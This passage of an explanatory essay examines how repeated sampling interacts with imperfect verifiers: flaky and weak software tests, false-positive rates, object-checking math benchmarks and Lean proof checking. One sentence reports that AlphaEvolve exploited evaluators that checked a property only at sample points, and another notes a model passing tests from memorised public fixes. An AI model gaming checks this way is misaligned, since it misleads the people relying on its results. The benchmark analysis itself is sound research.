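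Gemma-2B is a better test because it can evidently write programs that run. If one in 100,000 of its attempts at every problem had passed by luck, it would have solved about 13 of the 140 problems that way, more than it actually solved. Lucky passes must therefore be rarer than one in 100,000 on most of these problems. By comparison, a random guess is right one time in 1,000 on a mathematics problem whose answer is an integer from 0 to 999.

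### 250 attempts at real software issues

SWE-bench Lite contains 300 issues from open-source projects on GitHub. The model edits a project's code to fix an issue, and its patch counts as a fix if it passes the project's tests. One attempt is a whole session of searching and editing the code. Brown and colleagues found that DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model, solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250.

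Repeated sampling was also cheap. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total. A single attempt per issue solved 24.0% for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.7% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models and prices are from 2024, but repeated sampling can let a cheap model beat an expensive one whenever a reliable check is available.

The 56% depends heavily on how reliable the tests are. If one wrong patch in a thousand passed the tests, 250 attempts at an issue the model can't fix would produce at least one passing patch 22% of the time.

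### Tests that give the wrong verdict

Brown and colleagues found that on 34 of the 300 SWE-bench Lite issues (11.3%), the same patch could pass the tests on one run and fail on the next. On 30 of these, this happened even to the reference fix. Two failures that looked different occurred because Python sets have no fixed order, so a patch that doesn't sort them passes only when the items happen to come out in the expected order.

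Repeated sampling gives such patches many chances to pass. If a patch passes one run in five, at least one of ten attempts that produce it will pass 89% of the time. Brown's group therefore ran the unreliable suites 11 times and used the majority result, so such a patch would pass only 1.2% of the time. The results were similar when they left out all 34 issues.

Tests can also reject correct programs. For 122 of its test problems, CodeContests lists Python solutions known to be correct, and on 35 of these problems at least one listed solution failed. Some problems allow several correct outputs while the tests accept only one. Other tests use inputs that break the problem's rules, such as a zero where the problem specifies a positive number. Passing such tests again involves some guessing, because a correct program must also happen to produce the output the tests accept.

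Newer benchmarks have the same problem. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 issues that human reviewers had screened for unfair tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these issues that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and 59.4% had serious flaws in the tests or the description. In one case, the tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that does not appear in the issue.

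A model is unlikely to guess that name, but it may remember it, because the fixes are public. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In its chain of thought for one of them, it recalled the release notes of Django, a web framework, which mentioned a parameter that the tests required. A pass that comes from memory is weak evidence of either luck or programming skill.

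OpenAI then recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken. Some have tests that are too strict, and others have tests that an incomplete solution can pass. The best models had passed 80.3% of the tasks, so they must have passed at least about a third of the broken ones.

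### The limit on resampling

Suppose someone samples programs until one passes the tests and then uses that program. Let p be the probability that an attempt is correct and f the probability that a wrong program passes. Assume for now that correct programs always pass. Each attempt then has three possible outcomes:

- a correct program that passes, with probability p
- a wrong program that passes, with probability (1 − p)f
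- a wrong program that fails, with probability r = (1 − p)(1 − f)

Only a failure leads to another attempt. The first passing program therefore arrives on attempt n and is correct with probability r^(n−1) × p. Adding this up over all n gives p / (1 − r). Since 1 − r equals p + (1 − p)f, the accepted program is correct with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

With K attempts, the chance of ending up with a correct program is the fraction in this formula multiplied by 1 − r^K, the chance that at least one attempt passes. More attempts raise the second factor toward 1 but don't change the fraction.

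The table shows what happens when 1% of wrong programs pass.

| Solve rate p | Something passes within 100 attempts | Something correct appears within 100 attempts | An accepted program is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | practically 100% | practically 100% | 99% |
| 10% | practically 100% | practically 100% | 92% |
| 1% | 87% | 63% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 67% | 9.5% | 9% |
| 0 | 63% | 0% | 0% |

The same tests work very well for a strong model but are nearly useless for a weak one. The reported pass@100 is the "something passes" column, and in the last row it exactly matches the curve of a blind guesser with a 1% chance of passing on each try.

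False rejections lower the limit. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives a more general formula for it, τp / (τp + (1 − p)f), where τ is the probability that a correct program passes. If p and f are both 1% and the tests reject half of all correct programs, an accepted program is correct only 34% of the time instead of 50%. If the tests never accepted a wrong program, rejecting correct ones would only mean more attempts. When the tests do accept some wrong programs, each extra attempt is another chance for one to be accepted before a correct program is.

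### Weak models and false positives

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this limit on HumanEval and MBPP, a similar set of short Python problems. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ extend these benchmarks with many more tests. The study used the original tests as the verifier a user might have, and the extended tests to check whether an accepted program was correct. Most models wrote at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem and 50 per MBPP problem.

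The weaker a model was on a single attempt, the more often its accepted programs failed the extended tests. One such program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it converted decimals to integers. The original tests missed this error because they contained only integers. For some models, the share of accepted programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so no amount of resampling against the original tests would let them match that accuracy.

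The extended tests also have flaws. Stroebl and colleagues note that many of the problems don't specify what should happen in unusual cases. Some programs failed because they raised an error for an empty list instead of returning an empty list, though either behavior is arguably acceptable. Such failures would inflate the count of false positives, but they probably wouldn't explain why weaker models have more false positives.

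The formula helps explain the link with model strength, but f varies between models. Iyengar found that f rises with a model's ability on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and CodeContests, so wrong programs from stronger models are more likely to pass. This is compatible with the result from Stroebl's group, who measured the share of *accepted* programs that are wrong, because a strong model's mistakes can be harder to catch but much rarer. For example, 8% of accepted programs are wrong when p = 10% and f = 1%, but only about 1% are wrong when p = 80% and f = 5%.

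### Why the best number of attempts can be small

A wrong program that passes the tests may be worse than no program, since someone may deploy it. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a benefit of 1 and each accepted wrong program a penalty between 0 and 8, with no penalty for computing. When the penalty for a wrong program was 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. The best number was often below ten across their experiments.

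Their theoretical model shows why, using values measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+. Llama succeeds on 87% of attempts at easy problems, which make up 58% of the benchmark, and on 13% of attempts at the rest. A quarter of wrong programs pass the original tests. By the formula above, an accepted program is correct 96% of the time on an easy problem and 37% of the time on a hard one. Unlimited resampling would therefore raise true accuracy from 56% to 72%, and the score on the original tests to 100%.

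Suppose accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good. Each attempt on a hard problem then does more harm than good on average, because it has a 22% chance of doing harm and a 13% chance of doing good. The first two attempts are still worthwhile because they solve nearly all the easy problems. After two rejections, 97% of the remaining problems are hard, so it is better to stop. If a wrong program does twice as much harm, one attempt is best, and if it does ten times as much, it is better not to use the model at all.

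The best number of attempts depends a lot on the application and the model. If wrong programs do no harm, extra attempts never hurt. For the Code Llama models and Cohere's Command models, the share of false positives rose only gradually, so many more attempts were worthwhile when mistakes did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why these models differed from the others.

### A lucky pass is not a lucky answer

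Guessing the right integer and passing a test suite by luck both make a model look better than it is. The guessed integer is still correct, even though the reasoning isn't, but the program has a bug and may fail the first time someone gives it an unusual input.

The two kinds of luck also have different remedies. Better tests can reduce f without changing the programming problem, whereas lowering the guess rate of a four-option question from about 25% requires changing the question. An evaluator can also estimate f by running more tests on the accepted programs, without judging any reasoning.

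Lucky passes are probably also concentrated on problems whose tests have gaps, whereas guessing a letter works about equally well on every four-option question. In the HumanEval experiment, the original tests had a precision below 90% on 70 of 150 problems, meaning that more than a tenth of the programs they accepted were wrong, and these problems accounted for most of the effect. A coverage curve for code could therefore level off once the model has passed all the problems with weak tests, even though some of the passing programs are wrong.

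### How much stronger tests lower the scores

Several groups have since tried to close the gaps. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original fix changed. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) reports the results of running all of the developers' tests on patches from three tools.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, went further and had GPT-5 write new tests. GPT-5 first wrote tests for lines of code that the existing tests never reached. It then wrote deliberately faulty patches that passed all the tests so far, and added tests to catch them. The researchers ran the enlarged test suites on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, taken from the 30 best systems on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, and compared the results with those of UTBoost, an earlier method of adding tests.

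In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that reads a particular wrong solution to a programming contest problem and looks for an input that makes it fail.

| Benchmark | Added tests | Passing programs rejected | Fall in pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | All developer tests | 7.8% | 4.5 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | UTBoost | 1.0% | 0.7 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | SWE-ABS | 19.8% | 14.6 points |
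| Programming contests | CodeHacker | 2–7% | 1.7–3.5 points |

Under the SWE-ABS tests, the leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and its rank fell from first to fifth. On 150 tasks sampled from SWE-Bench Pro, scores fell by an average of 16.5 points, so a benchmark can be hard for models and still have weak tests.

Some of the rejected patches may be acceptable, though. Yu and colleagues found by hand that 53 of the 500 new test suites depended on details of the reference fix, and they corrected those suites. Excluding the 53 issues would reduce the average drop to 11.2 points. Their main example is a Django patch that fails if a database password is an integer instead of text. The bug is real, but their description of the issue doesn't mention such passwords, and not every maintainer would call the patch wrong.

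Contest problems specify the required behavior much more precisely, which may be one reason the drop there was smaller. The *CodeHacker* results also agree with both findings about model strength. DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 83.3% to 81.6%, and Qwen3-32B without extended reasoning fell from 51.0% to 47.5%. If the new tests are right, 2% of DeepSeek's accepted programs were wrong, compared with 7% of Qwen's. But 9% of DeepSeek's wrong programs had passed the original tests, compared with 7% of Qwen's.

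These percentages are for single attempts, and false positives can inflate pass@k more. If every problem's tests accepted 7% of wrong programs, ten attempts at a problem the model can't solve would include a passing program 52% of the time. The true inflation is probably smaller because the false positives cluster on problems with weak tests.

Shi and colleagues also found that the original CodeContests tests rejected only 76–78% of known wrong programs, while their strengthened tests rejected about 96%. Brown's group used the original tests, so some of the ten or so problems that Gemma-2B "solved" may be false positives. Rerunning the saved programs on the new tests would show how many.

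Adding more tests does not by itself make a suite accurate. *CodeContests+* (2025) reports much more accurate verdicts than the original CodeContests with a quarter as many tests. *CodeContests-O* (2026) reports that larger versions of CodeContests+, with three to five times as many tests, rejected up to 89% of wrong programs but also rejected more correct ones. *AetherCode* (2025) combined automatic test generation with expert review, and its tests gave the right verdict on every collected solution. A new model may still make mistakes that none of those solutions contained.

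### Tests that the user doesn't have

Even perfect tests don't cover everything that matters to a program's maintainers. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for how often they rejected human patches that the projects had accepted. Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the issue or broke other code, but others were only badly written. The models had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human contributor would.

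A more basic problem with treating coverage on SWE-bench as performance is that the hidden tests usually come from the same change that fixed the issue, so someone with an unfixed issue doesn't have them.

*CodeMonkeys* (Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues, 2025) generated ten candidate patches for each issue in SWE-bench Verified, and at least one passed the hidden tests on 69.8% of the issues. Choosing a candidate at random would have solved 45.8%. The system instead wrote its own tests, kept the three candidates that passed the most, and had a model write further tests to choose among them. It solved 57.4% of the issues, about halfway between random choice and perfect selection.

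## Constructed objects that a program can check

If a problem asks for a graph, a polynomial or a matrix with certain properties, the problem statement specifies what to check, and a short program can often check it. A programming problem instead needs tests, which someone has to write and which may miss a bug.

A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. A grid with 668 rows has 222,778 pairs of rows, and an ordinary computer can compare them all within seconds. Finding such a grid is much harder. Two random rows of this length agree in exactly half of their positions about 3% of the time, and every pair in the grid must do so at once. From 2005 until August 2026, 668 rows was the smallest size for which nobody knew whether a Hadamard matrix existed.

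### One formula, two questions

Take a logical formula with 20 variables, each true or false. The formula is a list of conditions such as "A is true or B is false". An assignment gives every variable a value, and it satisfies the formula if all the conditions hold. Suppose that exactly one of the 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible assignments satisfies the formula.

An evaluator could ask whether the formula can be satisfied, or ask for an assignment that satisfies it. The table shows how often random guessing succeeds, including for formulas with more than one satisfying assignment.

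| What the question asks for | Satisfying assignments | 1 guess | 10 guesses | 10,000 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 50% | 99.9% | practically 100% |
| An assignment | 1 | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.95% |
| An assignment | 100 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 61% |
| An assignment | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.95% | 99.99% |

Asking for the assignment makes the answer for the same formula about half a million times harder to guess. The last two rows show that a problem with a large answer space can still be guessable if it has many solutions, because the guess rate is the share of candidates that work.

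The assignment also proves that the answer is yes, because anyone can put the values into the formula and check each condition. If the formula has no satisfying assignment, there is no such object to check, so this kind of check can confirm a yes but not a no. With 20 variables, a computer can try all the assignments. With 300 variables there are about 2 × 10^90, which is too many to try, so a "no" needs a proof, which may be extremely long.

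### Measuring search

When the verifier is sound, pass@k is the user's success rate with k samples, because an object found by luck is still a real solution. Pass@k also shows how well the model searches, including by brute force.

Suppose a model finds the single satisfying assignment once in 1,000 attempts. It has an even chance of finding it within 693 attempts, while random guessing needs about 727,000, so each of the model's attempts does as much as roughly a thousand random ones. Trying the assignments in order, without repeats, takes 524,288 attempts for an even chance.

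But the comparison is not fair if the model can write and run code. A program that loops through all 1,048,576 assignments solves the problem in a single attempt, with no insight into the formula. A fair comparison has to count the candidates checked or the computing time used, and the baseline should be the best conventional algorithm rather than blind guessing.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applied AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, to 67 problems, most of which involve finding an object that maximizes or minimizes some quantity. In the standard mode, a language model writes a search program, which has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. An evaluator scores the program by the best object it finds. The system then shows the model some of the better programs, and the model writes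 variations on them.

AlphaEvolve matched the best known results on most of the problems and improved on several. It typically needs thousands of samples from the language model, while its predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions. But one sample can start a search through millions of candidates, as Georgiev and colleagues point out.

These sample counts don't fit the pass@k formula, because later attempts build on earlier ones. The evaluator also gives more information than pass or fail. On a problem about cylinders that must all touch each other, a score based on the distances between them worked better than a count of how many touched, because it rewarded near misses.

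Independent sampling can do surprisingly well on such problems. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared independent sampling with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem, enough for 500 to 800 rounds of ShinkaEvolve. Independent sampling did at least as well as ShinkaEvolve on four problems. A variant that showed the model a random selection of its earlier working programs did at least as well on six.

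ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so the exact counts could easily change. Independent sampling also did much worse than AlphaEvolve on one problem, which is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. It found 438, while AlphaEvolve had found 593, probably with a larger budget.

How the problem was formulated mattered more than the search method. On one problem, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve and all the methods in the comparison had lowered the published bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions, and every method they tested reached 0.3482. Some of the credit for a new record may therefore belong to the person who formulated the problem.

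Independent sampling is weakest when the model is very unlikely to write the right program, and an evolutionary search that keeps only the best scores can get stuck on variations of one idea. In *Distribution Matching Evolutionary Algorithms for Rare Event Sampling*, Gideoni and Gal (2026) choose the next program to build on with probability proportional to

R^β / p,

where R is the program's score, p is the probability the model gave to writing it, and β controls how strongly high scores count. Among equally good programs, this favors those the model was least likely to write. On problems that take many samples to solve, the method needed fewer samples than many existing ones.

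### Two benchmarks of unsolved problems

A verifier of this kind doesn't need a known answer, so an evaluator can use problems that nobody has solved. Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems began with 14 such problems and had 50 by the end of July 2026. Working mathematicians propose the problems, and each problem has its own verifier.

Some of the problems require a single object, such as a polynomial of degree 23 whose symmetries form the group M23. Others require an algorithm that produces a construction for every whole number. No program can test every number, so Epoch AI tests the algorithm on large numbers for which no construction is known.

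Epoch AI runs each model four times per problem, with up to a million output tokens per run. Four runs can easily miss rare successes, because a model that solves a problem in 5% of its attempts fails all four 81% of the time. Epoch AI doesn't report percentage scores, because it retires each problem once someone has solved it.

*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) presents HorizonMath, a set of 113 problems. Ten have known solutions and serve as a calibration set. The model submits a Python function that returns its answer.

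| Type of problem | What the model must supply | How the verifier checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Closed form | An exact formula for a number known only from numerical calculation | Compares up to 20 digits, after a language model has checked for forbidden methods |
| Record | An object that beats the best published one | Calculates the relevant quantity |
| Existence | An object that nobody has found | Checks every required property |

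The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol Max, solved 13 of the 113 problems (11.5%), seven of them from the calibration set. The other six were new results, three of which GPT-5.4 Pro had also found. Experts in the relevant fields verified all six. Wang and colleagues ran the models only once on nearly every problem because of the cost, so there is no coverage curve.

Attempts are a poor unit here because one attempt can test many candidates, as one of the new results shows. The problem is to slide 128 thin triangles over each other so that together they cover as little area as possible. AlphaEvolve had reached an area of 0.1148. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 0.1091 with a program that started from several arrangements and improved them step by step. Wang and colleagues had tried to choose problems that resist numerical optimization, but this program is a numerical optimizer. The record is valid and counts as one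 attempt, although the program tested a large number of arrangements.

### Objections to the format

Adamczewski and Bloom, whose own benchmark asks for formal proofs, raise four objections to both benchmarks. One is that a problem may have no solution of the required kind, and then every model scores zero on it at every k. Epoch AI accepts this and roughly estimates that between 10% and 40% of its problems are unsolvable. Even a perfect system's coverage would then level off between 60% and 90%, and nobody would know whether it had reached the limit.

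Epoch AI left out problems where mathematicians agree the object doesn't exist, but kept some where opinion was divided. One of these amounts to disproving the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that exotic four-dimensional spheres don't exist.

A solution can also exist but be too large to check. In September 2026, Epoch AI removed a problem because it was no longer confident that a small enough counterexample existed.

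Adamczewski and Bloom also object that numerical agreement is evidence, not proof. Wang and colleagues likewise regard their closed forms as strong conjectures until someone proves them. A wrong formula can match by coincidence when only a few digits are available. HorizonMath's prompts show at most five significant figures, and if a model tries a million formulas with values spread evenly between 1 and 10, about 11 will match a given five-figure number. The chance that any of them matches a number to 20 digits is about one in a hundred trillion.

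A model is much more likely to pass the 20-digit check by calculating the number numerically, without finding a formula. HorizonMath therefore uses a language model as a judge to look for forbidden methods. The judge rejected 43 answers from GPT-5.4 Pro that matched numerically, while only eight of GPT-5.4 Pro's answers counted as solutions. The score for closed forms therefore depends on a judge that can wrongly accept or reject answers, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

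The third objection is that people write the verifiers, and they make mistakes. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit evaluators that replaced a condition such as "positive everywhere" with a check at separate points, which a function can pass while being negative in between. Verifiers can also miss correct solutions, which led Epoch AI to remove two problems in July 2026, including one about knots that it had rated a potential breakthrough.

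Epoch AI tests its verifiers on problem variants with known solutions and has their code reviewed. The remaining risk of error depends on the problem. Comparing the rows of a Hadamard matrix takes a few lines of exact arithmetic, while some other verifiers rely on specialized mathematical software.

The most fundamental objection is that most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, not an object. In Epoch AI's commentary on the benchmark, the mathematician Dan Romik gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis. A disproof would fit the format because it could be a single counterexample, but a proof would not.

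Occasionally, an existing theorem makes it possible to prove a general statement by finding a single object. One of the HorizonMath results concerns Ramsey numbers, which give the size of the smallest party certain to include k people who all know each other or k who are all strangers. An upper limit on this size is a statement about every possible party, but mathematicians had already proved that any function meeting certain conditions yields such a limit, of roughly c^k people. GPT-5.4 Pro found a function that lowers c from 3.799 to 3.696.

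Epoch AI concedes that its format favors certain kinds of mathematics, and that AI may be especially good at them. It chose not to use formal proofs because some problems are hard to state in Lean and it wanted to measure mathematical ability separately from skill at formalizing. Bloom co-authored the objections and is also on the benchmark's editorial board. In his own commentary, he calls the two formats complementary and notes that formalizing an argument is often much harder than finding it.

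### Solutions to the open problems

Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson had published in 2019 but failed to prove. Other models could also solve it at least some of the time. Epoch AI later removed the problem because, in hindsight, it wasn't notable enough.

The Hadamard matrix of order 668 followed in August 2026. Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced it on social media and credited two other people and Claude. Nechita (2026), in *New Hadamard matrices*, reports that the announcement also filled all the other gaps up to order 2,000, and guesses that an optimizing search found the matrices. Adamczewski and Bloom call announced successes of this kind "a numerator without a denominator". Anyone can check the matrices without knowing how the team found them, but can't tell from them how many searches failed first.

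Verifying an object doesn't show who had the ideas behind it. Epoch AI provisionally credited the Hadamard matrix to AI. In the same month, it credited the M23 problem to humans, although one of the researchers who solved it said separating the human reasoning from the AI's would be practically impossible. In September, Epoch AI introduced a third label, "human + AI", for problems that AI was instrumental in solving but didn't solve autonomously.

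## Formal proofs checked in Lean

A short program can check an answer that is a graph or a matrix, but most open problems in mathematics require a proof. With Lean, a computer can also check proofs, provided someone writes both the statement and the proof in Lean's language.

### How Lean checks a proof

On paper, the proof that the sum of two even numbers is even takes one line: 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). A Lean proof has to supply the number m + n and a chain of rules that turns 2m + 2n into 2(m + n). Instead of writing such chains by hand, people usually write short commands called tactics, which Lean expands into a full proof where each step applies one rule. A small program called the kernel then checks every step and rejects the proof if any step is invalid. The kernel doesn't rely on the tactics, so if a faulty tactic produces an invalid proof, the kernel normally rejects it.

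A proof can use a few axioms and any theorem the kernel has already checked, including the thousands in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing step, but a proof that contains "sorry" is incomplete and doesn't count. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that the Lean proofs of ten results OpenAI released in August 2026 contain no "sorry".

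A benchmark must also check that the model proved the right theorem. Adamczewski and Bloom use a checker called Comparator for FrontierMath Erdős. It accepts a submission only if the statement exactly matches the evaluators' own copy, the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and the proof passes a fresh kernel check away from the machine the model used.

A wrong proof has practically no chance of passing Lean's check, so an accepted proof is reliable however the model found it, even if the first 9,999 attempts failed. By contrast, when a weak model resamples programs until one passes a test suite, the accepted program is often wrong.

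### The verdict and the proof

In FrontierMath Erdős, a model must prove or disprove each conjecture. The verdict alone, true or false, is easy to guess, sometimes with better than even odds. For example, one problem is to find the smallest number of colors needed to color the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same color. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, and the benchmark has a separate conjecture for each number. Someone who knows only this can answer "false" to all three and be right about two, but the answers get no credit without proofs in Lean.

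Allowing disproofs also means that a false conjecture is still solvable, whereas a search for an object that doesn't exist can never succeed. (A conjecture could still be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's axioms.)

A proof is much harder to guess. If it takes 20 steps and only one of ten plausible choices works at each step, random choices succeed on average once in 10^20 attempts. But some easy theorems need only one tactic, such as one that does arithmetic automatically. A model could prove these by trying the standard tactics in turn, much as it could try a list of common answers on MATH. The proofs would be valid but poor evidence that the model can reason.

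### Ten thousand attempts on MiniF2F

In 2024, Brown and colleagues tested repeated sampling on MiniF2F, a collection of mathematics problems translated into formal languages. Two Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, each made 10,000 attempts at a Lean proof for each of the 130 test problems that come from MATH. The models got no feedback from Lean and couldn't revise a failed proof. Coverage rose with the number of attempts, and both models exceeded the single-attempt score of GPT-4o, a much stronger model. For the same amount of computation, the smaller Llama always solved more problems than the larger one.

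On MATH, where an attempt ends in a short answer, the smaller model's coverage was far higher than the accuracy a user could get without the answer key. On MiniF2F, coverage equals the success rate a user can get, because the user can run the Lean checker on all 10,000 attempts and keep any proof that passes.

The two scores measure different tasks, though. The Lean version of a problem usually includes the answer, so instead of finding x, a model has to prove, for example, that x = 5. The translation therefore removes the step that a model could guess.

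Automatic checking also makes an experiment of this size possible, because each model produced 1.3 million proofs. First Proof, a project described by Adamczewski and Bloom, had experts grade AI proofs written in ordinary language. Its second round used thirty referees for 39 submissions, and experts would have to repeat that work for every new system. They could judge novelty and exposition as well as correctness, but they could not grade 10,000 attempts per problem.

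The MiniF2F curves were the clearest exception to the power law that Brown and colleagues fitted to their other results, so extrapolating them from a few hundred attempts to 10,000 would have been unreliable.

### Sixty-eight open problems

FrontierMath Erdős is far harder. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogs the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Each had to be important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each system got one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours. In the results published on September 1, 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures (3%), for $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

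Astra's score of 3% was not a lucky run, although two successes against zero would normally be weak evidence of a difference. Adamczewski and Bloom also ran Astra repeatedly, often with larger budgets, and it resolved the same two conjectures in all ten of its attempts at them, each time for less than $300. The other four systems had each failed at both.

Astra resolved five conjectures across all its attempts. The table uses the published cost of each success to show how many attempts succeeded at or below a given cost.

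| Conjecture | Outcome | Within $100 | Within $200 | Within $300 | At any budget tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 74 | Disproved | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | Proved | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 548 | Proved | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | Proved | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Average over all 68 | | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.9% | 4.7% |

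The bottom row is only a rough guide, because the attempts had different budgets and settings. Astra could also see how much money it had left, so it might have worked differently under a real limit of $100.

Conjecture 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of n whole numbers, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, in which every subset has a different sum. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra proved that no fixed fraction works.

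Astra tried most of the other conjectures repeatedly without success, making 172 attempts at 56 of them, or about three each. If Astra can resolve a conjecture one time in three, it will still fail three times in a row 30% of the time, so it may be able to resolve a few of the 56 with more attempts. There are unlikely to be many, because if there were ten such conjectures, Astra would almost certainly have resolved at least one.

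### Why the limit is in dollars

In the MiniF2F experiment, each attempt was one proof written from start to finish. An attempt at FrontierMath Erdős can last for days. The model drafts part of a proof, runs Lean, reads the errors, revises, and may hand parts of the work to copies of itself. Because one attempt contains many trials that the model itself checks with Lean, pass@1 for such a system has little in common with pass@1 for Llama in 2024.

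Measuring cost in dollars is more useful than counting internal trials, which aren't independent and vary greatly in length. It allows comparison between systems that work in different ways, and it helps a mathematician estimate what an answer is likely to cost. Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a resolution at about $10,000, based on $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate.

A fixed budget per attempt also limits what more attempts can achieve. The one successful attempt at conjecture 548 cost $363. If every proof of it costs Astra more than $300, ten attempts capped at $300 each will all fail, while a single attempt capped at $400 might succeed. A pass@k curve measured at a small budget could therefore level off even though the model can solve more problems with a larger one.

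Prices are an imperfect measure too. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices when the tests ran, so the evaluators used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Astra's failed attempts had therefore cost up to $572. Astra had also disproved conjecture 1 for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom excluded this result from the score because its cost exceeded the limit. Counting it would have raised the score from 3% to 4%.

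### Whether the statement is the right one

Earlier in 2026, George Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-search agent on all 353 statements of Erdős problems that volunteers and researchers had by then written in Lean. The agent resolved nine, or 2.5%. This figure isn't comparable to Astra's 3%, because the 353 statements were the ones available and included easier variants and separate parts of the same problem, whereas Bloom picked his 68 for their difficulty.

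The nine results also show that a correct proof can fail to answer the intended question. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the nine statements belong to seven problems, of which the agent unambiguously resolved only four. One of the other problems concerns the "density" of a set of numbers, a word with several technical meanings. The agent disproved the conjecture under one meaning and proved it under another, and a third version is still open.

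Small details in translating a statement into Lean can change whether it is true. In ordinary arithmetic, subtracting 1 from a number and then adding 1 always gives back the same number. This is false for Lean's natural numbers, because 0 − 1 is defined as 0, and adding 1 then gives 1. A careless translation of a hard conjecture can therefore be easy to disprove.

Repeated sampling would quickly find the flaw in a mistranslated statement, but it wouldn't increase the overall error as it does with weak software tests, because a mistranslation can spoil the result only for its own problem. If two of the 68 statements were wrong, they could add at most 3 percentage points to coverage, regardless of the number of attempts. An expert can also look for such errors in advance by reading the 68 short statements, without reading any proofs.

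Fifty of the statements came from a public library maintained by Google DeepMind. AI wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) says that they might still contain errors and that the company was seeking further expert review.

Users also have to trust the checking software. Epoch AI assumes that Lean has bugs, but expects false positives to be extremely rare and fairly easy to recognize. That seems reasonable, since a surprising proof of a famous conjecture attracts a lot of scrutiny.

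### When the mathematics is right but the formal proof is missing

A failure in Lean is harder to interpret than a success, because a model may find a correct argument and then run out of money while formalizing it. An OpenAI model's resolution of the unit distance conjecture, another Erdős problem, took 18 pages in ordinary language. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep theorem that the ordinary version could cite but that was missing from Mathlib.

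*LeanMarathon* (2026) tests formalization separately from discovery by starting from existing proofs. Its system formalized all seven target theorems from two research papers on Erdős problems. Aristotle, a commercial Lean agent, failed on both papers after tens of hours, which shows how hard formalization alone can be. In January 2026, Aristotle had formalized GPT-5.2 Pro's proofs of several minor Erdős problems, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

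The 3% and 0% scores are therefore lower bounds on the share of problems these systems can solve mathematically within the budget. The scores don't show how much higher the true shares are, because a failed attempt could be anything from a proof with no useful idea to one missing a single lemma.

A Lean check also doesn't show whether a result is new. One Erdős problem that GPT-5.2 Pro solved turned out to be from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

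### Results since September 2026

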